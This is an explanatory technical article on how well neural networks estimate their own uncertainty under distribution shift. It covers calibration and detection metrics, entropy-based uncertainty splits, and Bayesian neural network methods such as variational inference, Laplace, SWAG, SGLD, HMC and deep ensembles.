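# Uncertainty estimation under distribution shift with Bayesian neural networks and variational autoencoders

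## What is distribution shift, and how is a model's uncertainty measured?

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a machine-learning model was trained on and the data it is used on. Neural networks, the layered statistical models behind most current image and language systems, often become less accurate under such a shift, and their stated confidence often doesn't drop accordingly. Uncertainty estimation aims to correct this overconfidence by giving each prediction a number that rises when the prediction is likely to be wrong. Two families of models use randomness to do this. A Bayesian neural network treats its weights, the numbers learned during training, as uncertain. A variational autoencoder (VAE) represents each input with a short random vector, called the latent code, and can estimate how probable the input is.

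*Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (Sharma and Tapadiva, 2026) shows how badly classifiers of white blood cells can fail under distribution shift. The study used 15 pretrained image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of numerical features, and fitted a simple linear classifier for five cell types on top of each. The training images came from one make of scanner. On held-out images from the same source, the classifiers had a macro-F1, an accuracy measure that weights all cell types equally, between 0.98 and 0.997. They were then tested on the same five cell types in three other collections, photographed with other equipment (in one case a smartphone on a microscope). None scored above 0.704 on any of the three. The classifier built on DinoBloom-L, the best encoder on the original scanner, fell to 0.648, 0.552 and 0.385.

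The classifiers remained highly confident on the new collections. The average gap between their stated probabilities and how often they were right was 0.004 on the original scanner and 0.35 on the new collections. With a gap of 0.35, a classifier could report 90 per cent confidence but be right 55 per cent of the time.

### Kinds of shift

Each example in a dataset pairs an input x with a correct answer y, and the probability of a pair factors as p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x). Here p(x) describes which inputs occur, and p(y | x) describes how answers depend on inputs. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) defines covariate shift as a change in p(x) while p(y | x) stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. The brightness and contrast of the images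 change, but the correct label for a pedestrian does not.

Corruption is covariate shift that an experimenter produces on purpose, which makes its severity controllable. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark that much later work builds on, applied 16 kinds of distortion, including Gaussian blur, at five intensities each to two standard image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It also rotated handwritten digits by increasing angles. Rotation fits the definition of covariate shift less neatly, because an upside-down 6 looks like a 9 and so the same image can have a different correct label.

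*Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) illustrates a change of domain with a model that is trained on photographs of dogs and then used on drawings of them. A move to another hospital or scanner is also a change of domain, and such moves usually alter several things at once, including the habits of the people who assign the labels. So p(y | x) may change too, and calling the result covariate shift is then an approximation. Synthetic corruptions are also an unreliable substitute for real changes of domain. In the blood-cell study, synthetic changes of stain colour barely changed the DinoBloom features, yet the same encoder failed on cells from a different scanner.

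New classes are the most drastic case. A classifier that has learned only the ten digits cannot label a letter correctly, yet when Ovadia and colleagues tested such classifiers on letters, most of the methods they tried gave confident predictions. Researchers often call this semantic shift, but they define it differently. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) describes it as a change in the distribution of labels, while *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* describes it as a change in the relation between input and answer. *From Local Geometry* also separates far cases, where the new classes look nothing like the old ones, from near cases, where they resemble the old ones and are harder to spot. Below, an out-of-distribution (OOD) input is any input drawn from a distribution other than the training one, whether or not its class is new.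 An input drawn from the training distribution is in-distribution.

### Accuracy, calibration and detection

"Handling shift well" can mean staying accurate, staying calibrated or detecting OOD inputs, which are three separate abilities. A calibrated model's stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so about 70 per cent of the predictions it makes with 70 per cent confidence should be correct. A model detects OOD inputs by giving them a score that sets them apart from familiar ones.

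If a classifier's accuracy and confidence both drop to 60 per cent, it is still calibrated but much less useful. For new classes, only detection makes sense, because there is no correct answer against which to check accuracy or calibration. Detection and calibration can also conflict. If a mild blur leaves accuracy unchanged, good detection requires higher uncertainty scores on the blurred images, but good calibration requires the same confidence as before. Ovadia and colleagues want uncertainty to grow with shift on the assumption that the shift reduces accuracy.

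Good calibration on familiar data does not guarantee good calibration on new data. The usual fix, temperature scaling, divides a network's raw outputs by a single number T, chosen on held-out data, before turning them into probabilities. This doesn't change the ranking of the classes, so accuracy stays the same. For the blood-cell classifiers, a temperature fitted on the original scanner reduced the average gap on the new collections only from 0.35 to 0.32. A temperature fitted with labelled cells from each new collection reduced it to 0.07, but a laboratory with those labels would already know about the problem.

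Temperature scaling can also make a model more confident in its wrong answers on shifted data. Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, trained two chest X-ray classifiers on one hospital system's images and tested them on another's. The classifiers were slightly underconfident on the first system's data, so the fitted temperatures were below one and pushed all probabilities toward 0 or 1. On the second system's images, this raised average confidence in wrong answers for all four combinations of network and disease, for instance from 0.833 to 0.864 for one network on pneumothorax (a collapsed lung).

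Overconfidence under shift is common but not universal. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) compares older and newer image classifiers on ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-A, two collections of real photographs that differ from the ImageNet training data. Calibration worsened in the older models but held steady in the newer ones, and ConvNeXt, a recent design, tended to be underconfident. The blood-cell study also used some recent encoders, including DINOv2 and EVA-02, but the classifiers on top of them still failed. How calibration changes probably depends at least as much on the particular shift and how the final classifier was fitted as on the age of the network.

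### Two sources of uncertainty

*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, and more data of the same kind would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited knowledge of the right model, and more data could reduce it. For example, a weather forecaster may be quite sure that the chance of rain is 50 per cent, in which case her uncertainty about rain is aleatoric. If she puts the chance at 20 per cent but has little confidence in that figure because she has few data, she also has epistemic uncertainty. Unfamiliar inputs should raise epistemic uncertainty, since the training data provide little evidence about which of many possible models is right for those inputs.

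A single network outputs a single set of probabilities, which cannot show the difference. Several networks can. They may be samples of weights from a Bayesian neural network or the members of a deep ensemble, which is several networks trained independently from different starting points. Either way, let M members predict the class distributions p₁, …, p_M, and let p̄ be their average. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is:

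$$H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

It is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes are equally likely. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The entropy of the average prediction then splits exactly:

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} \;=\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} H(p_m)}_{\text{aleatoric}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} \mathrm{KL}(p_m \,\|\, \bar p)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

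KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_c q_c \ln \frac{q_c}{p_c}$$

This distance is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The last term of the split is the members' average distance from their common mean, so it measures how much they disagree. In information theory, this term is called the mutual information between the answer and the choice of member, which is how much one would expect to learn about the answer from being told which member is right.

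Suppose there are two members and two classes. If one member predicts (0.9, 0.1) and the other predicts (0.1, 0.9), their average is (0.5, 0.5), which has an entropy of ln 2, or 0.693 nats. Each member's own prediction has an entropy of 0.325 nats, and the remaining 0.368 comes from disagreement between the members. If both members predict (0.5, 0.5), the total is again 0.693 nats, but all of it is aleatoric.

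| Two members' predictions | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| (0.99, 0.01) and (0.99, 0.01) | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |

The bottom row is dangerous when both members give that answer for a letter they have mistaken for a digit, because both parts of the split are then low. The formula can only measure disagreement among the members it is given, so detecting such errors depends on whether those members come to disagree on inputs unlike the training data.

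The split has drawn much criticism even as a measure of the uncertainty in the members' predictions. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, proved that the epistemic term is not largest under complete ignorance. Suppose there are two classes and a great many members, whose probabilities for the first class are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the usual way to represent complete ignorance. The total uncertainty is 0.693 nats, of which 0.5 counts as aleatoric and only 0.193 as epistemic. If half the members instead assign the first class a probability of 0 and the other half assign it 1, the total is the same but all of it is epistemic, even though only two candidate probabilities remain.

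Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, object to the labels "aleatoric" and "epistemic". The average entropy is meant to capture the uncertainty that would remain after unlimited data, but with finite data it only estimates that quantity, and the estimate can be far off. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, add that the same variability may count as aleatoric under one choice of model and input features and as epistemic under another.

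An alternative based on variance splits p̄_c(1 − p̄_c), for a single class c, into the average of p_c(1 − p_c) over the members plus the variance of p_c between them. The first row of the table becomes 0.25 = 0.09 + 0.16, and the second becomes 0.25 = 0.25 + 0. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) adopts this version because it avoids the failures that Wimmer and colleagues identified. The same paper cites work by Tomov and colleagues in which existing epistemic estimates dropped to nearly random performance when the data themselves were ambiguous, a problem that a different formula would not obviously fix.

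A practical test also gave mixed results. In *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift*, Sørensen, Richter and colleagues (2026) trained networks to recognise sleep stages in electrical recordings from rodents. Two experts had independently scored part of the data, and stretches where they disagreed should have high aleatoric uncertainty. As expected, epistemic uncertainty was generally worse than total entropy at finding these stretches. Aleatoric uncertainty should have been better than total entropy, but it was not consistently so.

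### Scores for accuracy, calibration and detection

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap quoted for the blood-cell classifiers. To compute it, one sorts N predictions into bins B_s by confidence, takes the difference between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the differences in proportion to bin size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_s \frac{|B_s|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_s) - \mathrm{conf}(B_s)\bigr|$$

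The measured calibration error depends on the choice of bins. Ovadia and colleagues also point out that it has a trivial optimum. A model that ignores its input and always outputs how common each class is will be perfectly calibrated, but its predictions will not help distinguish one input from another.

In the X-ray study, one network had an ECE of just 0.022 for pneumothorax on the new hospital's images, yet its average confidence on wrong answers was 0.833. Zhang and colleagues rightly see this as a danger that ECE does not reveal, but part of the effect is arithmetic. A perfectly calibrated classifier that always reported 83 per cent confidence would be wrong 17 per cent of the time, with 83 per cent confidence on every error. Such a classifier cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones, and assessing that ability requires other measures.

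The log score is the logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the correct class, averaged over examples; zero is perfect and lower is worse. The Brier score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the ideal prediction, which gives 1 to the correct class and 0 to the others; lower is better. (Some authors also divide by the number of classes.) Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster does best on average by reporting the true probabilities, and both reward accuracy and calibration. The log score is more sensitive to extreme errors. If the probability of the correct class falls from 0.01 to 0.001, the log score goes from −4.6 to −6.9, while the Brier score for two classes only goes from 1.96 to about 2.00.

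The standard measure for detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a score, such as predictive entropy, ranks a random OOD input as more unusual than a random in-distribution one, so random guessing gives 0.5. Medical papers usually call the same quantity AUC and use it to measure how accurately a classifier ranks sick patients above healthy ones.

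A risk-coverage curve shows how a model's error rate changes as it withholds its least confident predictions. Coverage is the share of inputs that still get a prediction, and risk is the error rate on those inputs. If uncertainty tracks error well, risk falls quickly as coverage shrinks, and the area under the curve is small.

The rodent study shows why no one of these measures is enough. It trained classifiers on recordings of ordinary laboratory mice, then tested them on five other groups of animals that differed in genotype, laboratory or species. The table gives the results for four classifiers without Bayesian averaging: two established rodent sleep-scoring tools (Spindle and Somnotate) and two plain neural networks.

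| Classifier | Macro-F1, familiar (%) | Macro-F1, shifted (%) | Log score, shifted | Detection AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-Sleep | 89.7 | 76.0 | −0.481 | 0.72 |
| CNN-GRU | 90.5 | 77.1 | −0.423 | 0.75 |
| Spindle | 89.2 | 79.6 | −0.676 | 0.88 |
| Somnotate | 90.4 | 72.1 | −0.863 | 0.86 |

The four models perform almost equally on familiar data. Under shift, Somnotate has the worst accuracy and log score but is second best at detection. Spindle has the best accuracy and detection, but its probabilities are much worse than those of either plain network. These rankings can differ because detection is scored by AUROC, which measures only whether entropy is higher on shifted recordings than on familiar ones. A model can have a high AUROC even if its uncertainty is far too low or is highest on the wrong stretches of a recording. Four of the five shifted groups contain only four to eight recordings,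 so small differences in the table mean little.

### Variational inference

The entropy split takes the members as given. Bayesian statistics supplies a principle for choosing them. Write u for any unknown quantity and D for the data. The prior p(u) is the probability distribution over u before the data are taken into account, and the posterior p(u | D) is the distribution afterwards. Bayes' rule connects the two:

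$$p(u \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid u)\,p(u)}{p(D)}, \qquad p(D) = \int p(D \mid u)\,p(u)\,du$$

The denominator is impossible to compute when u stands for millions of network weights, because it sums over every possible value of u.

Variational inference replaces the intractable posterior by the closest member of a simpler family of distributions, often Gaussians with adjustable means and spreads. Call the candidate q(u), and let "closest" mean the smallest KL(q ‖ p(u | D)). This divergence contains the very posterior that no one can compute, but substituting Bayes' rule into it and rearranging gives

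$$\ln p(D) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q}\bigl[\ln p(D \mid u)\bigr] - \mathrm{KL}\bigl(q(u) \,\|\, p(u)\bigr)}_{\text{ELBO}} + \mathrm{KL}\bigl(q(u) \,\|\, p(u \mid D)\bigr)$$

where 𝔼 with the subscript q means an average over values of u drawn from q. The last term is never negative, so the first two together can never exceed the log-probability of the data. Hence their name, the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. Every piece of the ELBO can be computed or estimated by sampling. And because ln p(D) does not depend on q, any change to q that raises the ELBO must shrink the distance to the posterior by the same amount. Its first term rewards values of u that explain the data well, and its second penalises q for straying from the prior.

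KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. It is 0.368 from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.5), as in the worked example, but 0.511 in the other direction. KL(q ‖ p(u | D)) becomes very large where q puts probability and the posterior has almost none, but it increases little when q leaves out a region that the posterior covers. A single Gaussian fitted to a posterior with two well-separated peaks therefore tends to fit only one of them. Gillis and Trappenberg count this among the main weaknesses of the method for network weights. An approximation that misses half of the plausible models will usually understate epistemic uncertainty.

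Training needs the gradient of the ELBO, the direction in which to nudge the mean μ and the spread σ of q. But the ELBO contains an average over random draws from q, and one cannot differentiate through a random draw as it stands. The reparametrisation trick moves the randomness out of the way. Instead of drawing u from a Gaussian with mean μ and spread σ, one draws ε from a fixed standard Gaussian and sets

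$$u = \mu + \sigma\varepsilon$$

For a given ε, u is now a smooth function of μ and σ, so the standard methods for training networks apply. We can check this with the average of u², which is μ² + σ² and so has derivatives 2μ with respect to μ and 2σ with respect to σ. For a single draw, the corresponding derivatives of (μ + σε)² are 2u and 2uε, which average to 2μ and 2σ over many draws. The trick requires that samples from q can be written as a smooth function of noise with a fixed distribution. This is possible for Gaussians, but not directly for a choice among discrete options.

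Both families of models use this tool, but on different unknowns. In a Bayesian neural network, u is the set of weights, and there is one posterior for the whole training set. Each draw from q gives a different version of the network, and the entropy split uses the disagreement between these versions about a new input. In a VAE, u is the latent code z, the data D are a single input x, and every input has its own posterior. The ELBO is then a lower bound on ln p(x), the log-probability density of that input under the model. The VAE's weights are usually single values rather than distributions, and they are trained along with q. Because ln p(x) therefore changes during training, a higher ELBO can mean a better model of the inputs, a closer approximation to the posterior, or both.

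## How does a Bayesian neural network turn uncertain weights into uncertain predictions?

A Bayesian neural network makes a prediction by averaging the outputs of many versions of the same network, each with different weights. Versions with a higher posterior probability count for more. Write w for the full set of weights and D for the training data. The prediction for a new input x is then

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw$$

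where p(y | x, w) is the output of the network with weights w, and p(w | D) is the posterior. This is the predictive integral, and its result is called the Bayesian model average.

Averaging over the posterior can make a prediction less confident than using the mean weight alone. Suppose a classifier with a single weight w chooses between classes A and B, and gives A the probability s(wx), where s(a) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ). Suppose also that the posterior for w is a Gaussian with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. At x = 10, the mean weight gives class A a probability above 0.9999. But w has a 16 per cent chance of being negative, and most of those negative values make class B almost certain. Averaging over the posterior therefore lowers the probability of class A to 0.84.

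Ordinary training skips this average. As Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues (2021), in *Laplace Redux*, explain, the usual training loss is the negative logarithm of the posterior density, up to a constant:

$$U(w) = -\ln p(D \mid w) - \ln p(w)$$

The first term is the standard classification loss. The second is the regulariser, and the common penalty on squared weights corresponds to a Gaussian prior centred on zero. Minimising U gives the single weight setting with the highest posterior density, known as the maximum a posteriori (MAP) solution. In the example, the MAP solution is w = 1, which gives a confidence of over 0.9999.

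Nobody can compute the predictive integral exactly for a realistic network. A linear model with Gaussian noise has a formula for it, but a network doesn't because its layers are nonlinear. Numerical integration fails too, since a grid with ten values per weight would have 10^1,000,000 points for a network with a million weights. The posterior also has many separate peaks, partly because swapping two hidden units and their connections changes the weights but not the function the network computes.

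Practical methods therefore replace the posterior with an approximation q, draw S sets of weights from it, and average:

$$p(y \mid x, D) \approx \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} p(y \mid x, w_s), \qquad w_s \sim q(w)$$

The sampling error shrinks with the square root of S. In the one-weight example, an estimate from 30 draws is typically off by about 0.06. Errors in q are harder to reduce because more draws don't help. Many methods place q in one basin, a region of weight space around one trained solution, while others combine several basins.

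### Learning the distribution during training

Mean-field variational inference gives each weight an independent Gaussian distribution. *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues, 2015) presents a practical algorithm for this, called Bayes by Backprop. Its loss is the negative ELBO, with the weights as the latent variables. Each training step uses the reparametrisation trick to draw a set of weights, w = μ + σε. The algorithm stores ρ and computes σ = ln(1 + e^ρ), which keeps σ positive. It then evaluates ln q(w) − ln p(w) − ln p(D | w), a one-sample estimate of the loss, and moves μ and ρ down its gradient. Both updates use the ordinary gradient with respect to w, which takes most of the computation. So although the network has twice as many parameters as usual, a step with one sample takes little more computation than a normal training step.

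Training uses small batches of data, so each batch's loss must include a share of the ELBO's KL term. Blundell and colleagues got good results by giving about half of the term to the first batch in each pass over the data, a quarter to the next, and so on. They also used a prior that mixes a narrow and a wide Gaussian, and kept its widths fixed. When they tried to learn the widths, the prior quickly adapted to the poor initial weights and then penalized the weights for moving away.

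Bayes by Backprop has been hard to scale up. Farquhar (2022), in *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks*, traces part of the difficulty to the geometry of high-dimensional Gaussians. A sample of d independent weights, each with spread σ, lies about σ√d from the mean. With 25 million weights and a spread of 0.01, that distance is 50. Almost every sample therefore falls on a thin shell, or "soap bubble", far from the mean, and the gradients vary greatly between samples. Farquhar proposes a modified distribution, the radial Gaussian, that avoids this effect.

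Farquhar argues that another seemingly serious flaw, the assumption of independent weights, does less harm in deep networks. Suppose two signals pass through separate weights a₁ and a₂ and then through a shared weight b. Their overall weights, a₁b and a₂b, are generally correlated even if a₁, a₂ and b are all independent. Farquhar shows that, under mild assumptions, three sufficiently wide layers of independent weights can express any distribution over predictions. A good mean-field approximation therefore exists, but training may not find it.

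A more recent algorithm, IVON (Improved Variational Online Newton), keeps the independent Gaussians but changes how they are learned. Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, designed it to resemble Adam, the standard optimiser for large networks, which adapts the step size for each weight. At each step, IVON draws weights w from q, computes the gradient g of the average loss, and estimates the curvature of the loss for each weight as

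$$\hat h = g \cdot \frac{w - \mu}{\sigma^2}$$

To see why this works, take a loss of ½h(w − c)², whose curvature is h. Its gradient is h(w − c), and multiplying by (w − μ)/σ² and averaging over draws gives exactly h. IVON keeps running averages of g and ĥ, written ḡ and h below, and uses them to update the mean and the spread:

$$\mu \leftarrow \mu - \alpha\,\frac{\bar g + \delta\mu}{h + \delta}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N(h+\delta)}}$$

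Here α is the step size, δ is the strength of the regulariser and N is the number of training examples. A weight gets a small spread if the loss rises steeply around it or if N is large.

Training with IVON takes nearly the same amount of computation as training with AdamW, a common variant of Adam. Shen and colleagues used IVON to train a 773-million-parameter version of the language model GPT-2 from scratch, reaching a validation perplexity of 12.6, compared with 13.0 for AdamW. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the next word, so lower is better. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 network trained with IVON was 77.5 per cent accurate, with an ECE of 0.022. With plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights using random batches of data, accuracy was 76.6 per cent and ECE was 0.038.

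Those figures come from averaging the predictions of 64 weight samples. With the mean weights alone, IVON's accuracy was almost the same, at 77.3 per cent, but its ECE was 0.035. The difference was larger for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, where the ECE was 0.021 with averaging and 0.152 with the mean weights, which was worse than SGD's 0.113. IVON's calibration therefore depends heavily on sampling, so prediction takes a lot of compute even though training does not.

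Variational gradient descent is simpler still. It gives every weight the same fixed variance σ² and learns only the means. Ghosh, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Learning Finds Flatter Solutions at the Edge of Stability*, analyse the update

$$\mu \leftarrow \mu - \eta\,\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} \nabla U(\mu + \varepsilon_s), \qquad \varepsilon_s \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

which is ordinary gradient descent with noise added to the weights before each gradient is computed. The noise steers training towards flat regions, where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss. Consider a single weight at distance m from the minimum of a quadratic loss with curvature λ. Ordinary gradient descent moves closer to the minimum only if λ < 2/η. With the noise, the expected loss falls only if

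$$\lambda < \frac{2}{\eta}\cdot\frac{m^2}{m^2 + \sigma^2/S}$$

This limit is always lower, so sharp regions become unstable. Ghosh and colleagues proved a general version of this result for quadratic losses. In experiments on CIFAR-10 with three kinds of network, variational gradient descent found flatter solutions with higher test accuracy than gradient descent did. However, the method is limited as a source of uncertainty because the user chooses σ, so the spread of the weights contains no information about how tightly the data constrain each weight.

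### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout is a common regulariser that switches off randomly chosen units at each training step. Practitioners normally turn it off when the network makes predictions, but Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving it on. Their method runs the same input through the network T times, with different units switched off each time, and averages the outputs. It needs no change to training, and the T passes can run in parallel.

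If a unit stays on with probability p, the implied posterior is a distribution in which all its outgoing weights together take their trained values with probability p and are zero otherwise. Gal and Ghahramani showed that training with dropout approximately minimises the KL divergence from this distribution to the posterior of a deep Gaussian process, a probabilistic model that defines a distribution over functions directly. For regression, the predictive variance is the variance across the T outputs plus a constant for noise in the data.

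Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, object that any sensible approximation to a posterior has to depend on the data, whereas users often set the dropout rate by hand. A weight with trained value m that is kept with probability p has mean pm and standard deviation m√(p(1 − p)). If p is fixed at 0.9, the standard deviation is a third of the mean however many examples the network saw, whereas in a true posterior this relative spread would normally shrink as data accumulates. Training can still change m and make the outputs less sensitive to missing units, so the uncertainty of the predictions does depend on the data to some extent. Later variants such as concrete dropout also learn the rate.

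### Fitting a distribution around a trained network

The Laplace approximation starts from a network that someone has already trained. At the MAP solution the slope of U is zero, so close to that point the loss is approximately quadratic:

$$U(w) \approx U(w_{\text{MAP}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(w - w_{\text{MAP}})^{\top} H\, (w - w_{\text{MAP}})$$

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. The posterior is proportional to e^(−U), and the exponential of a negative quadratic is a Gaussian. The approximation is therefore a Gaussian centred on the MAP solution with covariance H⁻¹. It is narrow in directions where the loss curves sharply and wide in directions where the loss is flat.

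For a ResNet-50, with 25.6 million weights, H has about 650 trillion entries, which is too many to work with directly. One option is to keep only the diagonal, which ignores all correlations between weights. Another, KFAC, treats each layer separately and represents its block of H by two much smaller matrices, which retains some correlations within the layer. The common option that needs the least computation is to apply the Laplace approximation only to the last layer and keep all other weights at their MAP values.

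Daxberger and colleagues compared these options on small image datasets. Diagonal approximations did significantly worse than KFAC. For already trained networks, the last-layer version usually beat the version over all weights, which tended to underfit. This is odd from a Bayesian point of view, because the last-layer version ignores the uncertainty in most of the weights. A likely reason is that the quadratic approximation is only accurate near the MAP solution, and most samples from a wide Gaussian over millions of weights fall outside that region. Drawing weights from the full approximation can work poorly, and a common fix is to replace the network with its linear approximation around the MAP solution when making predictions.

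The last layer is already linear in its weights, so a Gaussian over them gives a Gaussian over the outputs without any sampling. For two classes, if the output before the function s has mean m and variance v, a standard formula approximates the averaged probability:

$$p \approx s\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1 + \pi v/8}}\right)$$

In the one-weight example, m = 10 and v = 100, and the formula gives a probability of 0.83, close to the true 0.84. The formula moves the probability towards one half but never past it, so the predicted class stays the same. Prediction takes a single pass through the network and a little extra arithmetic. But all earlier layers remain fixed, so if they map an unfamiliar input to the same features as a familiar one, the two inputs get identical uncertainty.

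SWAG (stochastic weight averaging-Gaussian) fits a Gaussian to the weights along the optimiser's path, so it doesn't need the Hessian. Maddox, Garipov and colleagues (2019), in *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, take a trained network and continue running SGD with a high, constant step size, so that the weights keep moving around the basin. They save the weights at regular intervals and use their average as the Gaussian's mean. The covariance is the average of a diagonal matrix, which holds the variance of each weight, and a low-rank matrix, which is built from the last K deviations from the running average and captures the main correlations. SWAG stores K + 2 vectors the size of the network.

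Maddox and colleagues used 30 samples of the weights for each prediction. Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale signals using averages collected from the training data. These averages must be recomputed for each sample. On ImageNet, each recomputation used a tenth of the training images, so 30 samples required the equivalent of three passes over the training set.

The theory that inspired SWAG treats the path of SGD as a set of samples from the posterior, but Maddox and colleagues found that its assumptions do not hold for deep networks. They instead support SWAG with empirical evidence that the fitted Gaussian matched the shape of the posterior well along the main directions in which SGD moved. But those directions cover only a tiny part of weight space, and Maddox and colleagues expect SWAG to underestimate the variance in most other directions.

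### Sampling from the posterior

Sampling methods do not assume a Gaussian or any other fixed shape. They generate a sequence of weight settings that, in the long run, visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. Welling and Teh, in *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, showed that a small change to SGD can do this. The method, usually called SGLD, adds Gaussian noise to every step:

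$$w_{k+1} = w_k - \eta\,\nabla \hat U(w_k) + \sqrt{2\eta}\;\varepsilon_k, \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

Here Û is the loss estimated from a small batch and η is the step size. The gradient pulls the weights towards the MAP solution while the noise pushes them away. If the posterior for a single weight is a Gaussian with variance v, and the gradients are exact, the sequence settles into a distribution with variance

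$$\frac{v}{1 - \eta/(2v)}$$

For v = 1 and η = 0.1 this is 1.05, about 5 per cent too large, and the error disappears as η approaches zero. But the sampler explores more slowly with smaller steps. In practice η stays above zero and the small batches add their own noise, so the samples are biased. Training takes about as much compute as a long SGD run, plus storage for the saved weights.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) removes the bias at enormous expense. It treats the weights as the position of a particle sliding over the surface U, and repeats these steps:

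1. Give the particle a random momentum r, drawn from a standard Gaussian.
2. Simulate its motion in many small "leapfrog" steps, each of which needs the gradient of U over the entire training set.
3. Compute the total energy, U(w) + ½‖r‖², at the start and end. Accept the end point with probability min(1, e^(start − end)), and otherwise stay at the starting point.

If the simulation were perfect, it would conserve energy and HMC would accept every end point. The finite leapfrog steps introduce errors, which HMC corrects by accepting or rejecting the end point in its last step. HMC needs all the data for this step because a small batch gives only a noisy value of the energy. Chen (2014), in *Stochastic Gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo*, found that using small batches without any other change can give arbitrarily bad results, and added a friction term to counteract the noise.

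Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, ran HMC with the full training set on modern networks, including a 20-layer image classifier, using 512 of Google's TPU chips. Each sample requires one gradient for every leapfrog step along the particle's path, and they recommend a path length of π/2 times the prior's standard deviation. With a standard deviation of 0.2 and a step size of 0.00001, one sample would take about 31,000 passes over the training data. Larger steps require fewer passes but are less accurate. Raising the step size from 0.00001 to 0.0005 cut the average acceptance probability from 72 to 12.5 per cent.

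Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) is mainly used to check methods that need less computation, although it is not quite an exact reference. Separate runs agreed closely on most predictions, but for some individual weights they had clearly not converged to the same distribution. HMC is therefore a more trustworthy standard for predictions than for weights.

### Training several networks

A deep ensemble is the simplest way to cover more than one basin. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues train M networks (five by default) on the same data and average their predicted probabilities. The networks differ only in their random starting weights and the order in which they see the data. The more traditional approach of training each network on a random resample of the data made results worse. A resample contains only about 63 per cent of the distinct examples, and neural networks benefit from seeing all of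 them.

For regression, each member outputs a mean μ_m and a variance σ_m². The variance of the combined prediction is the average of the σ_m², which reflects noise in the data, plus the variance of the μ_m, which reflects disagreement between members. The paper also trained members on inputs slightly altered to increase the loss, but this step is optional.

MultiSWAG, introduced in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (2020), runs SWAG separately for each member of an ensemble. As *Visualizing the Diversity of Representations Learned by Bayesian Neural Networks* (2022) writes it, the approximate posterior is an equal mixture of Gaussians:

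$$q(w) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathcal{N}(w;\, \mu_m, \Sigma_m)$$

The ensemble covers different basins, and each Gaussian adds variation within one basin. On CIFAR-100, Maddox and colleagues found that a single SWAG model had a better log score (−0.660) than an ensemble of three ordinary networks (−0.692) and nearly matched an ensemble of five (−0.648). An ensemble of three SWAG models reached −0.618, so the two kinds of variation seem to be partly complementary.

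### What the methods cost

In the table, S is the number of weight samples per prediction and M the number of independently trained networks.

| Method | Form of the approximate posterior | Networks trained | Passes per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAP solution | One point | 1 | 1 |
| Bayes by Backprop, IVON | Independent Gaussian for each weight | 1 | S |
| Variational gradient descent | Gaussians with one fixed variance | 1 | S |
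| Monte Carlo dropout | Each unit's outgoing weights on or off | 1 | S |
| Last-layer Laplace | Gaussian over the last layer, one point elsewhere | 1 | 1 |
| SWAG | Gaussian with the main correlations | 1, plus extra SGD | S (often 30) |
| SGLD | Samples saved from one noisy run | 1 long run | S |
| HMC | Samples saved from a corrected simulation | Thousands of passes over the data per sample | S |
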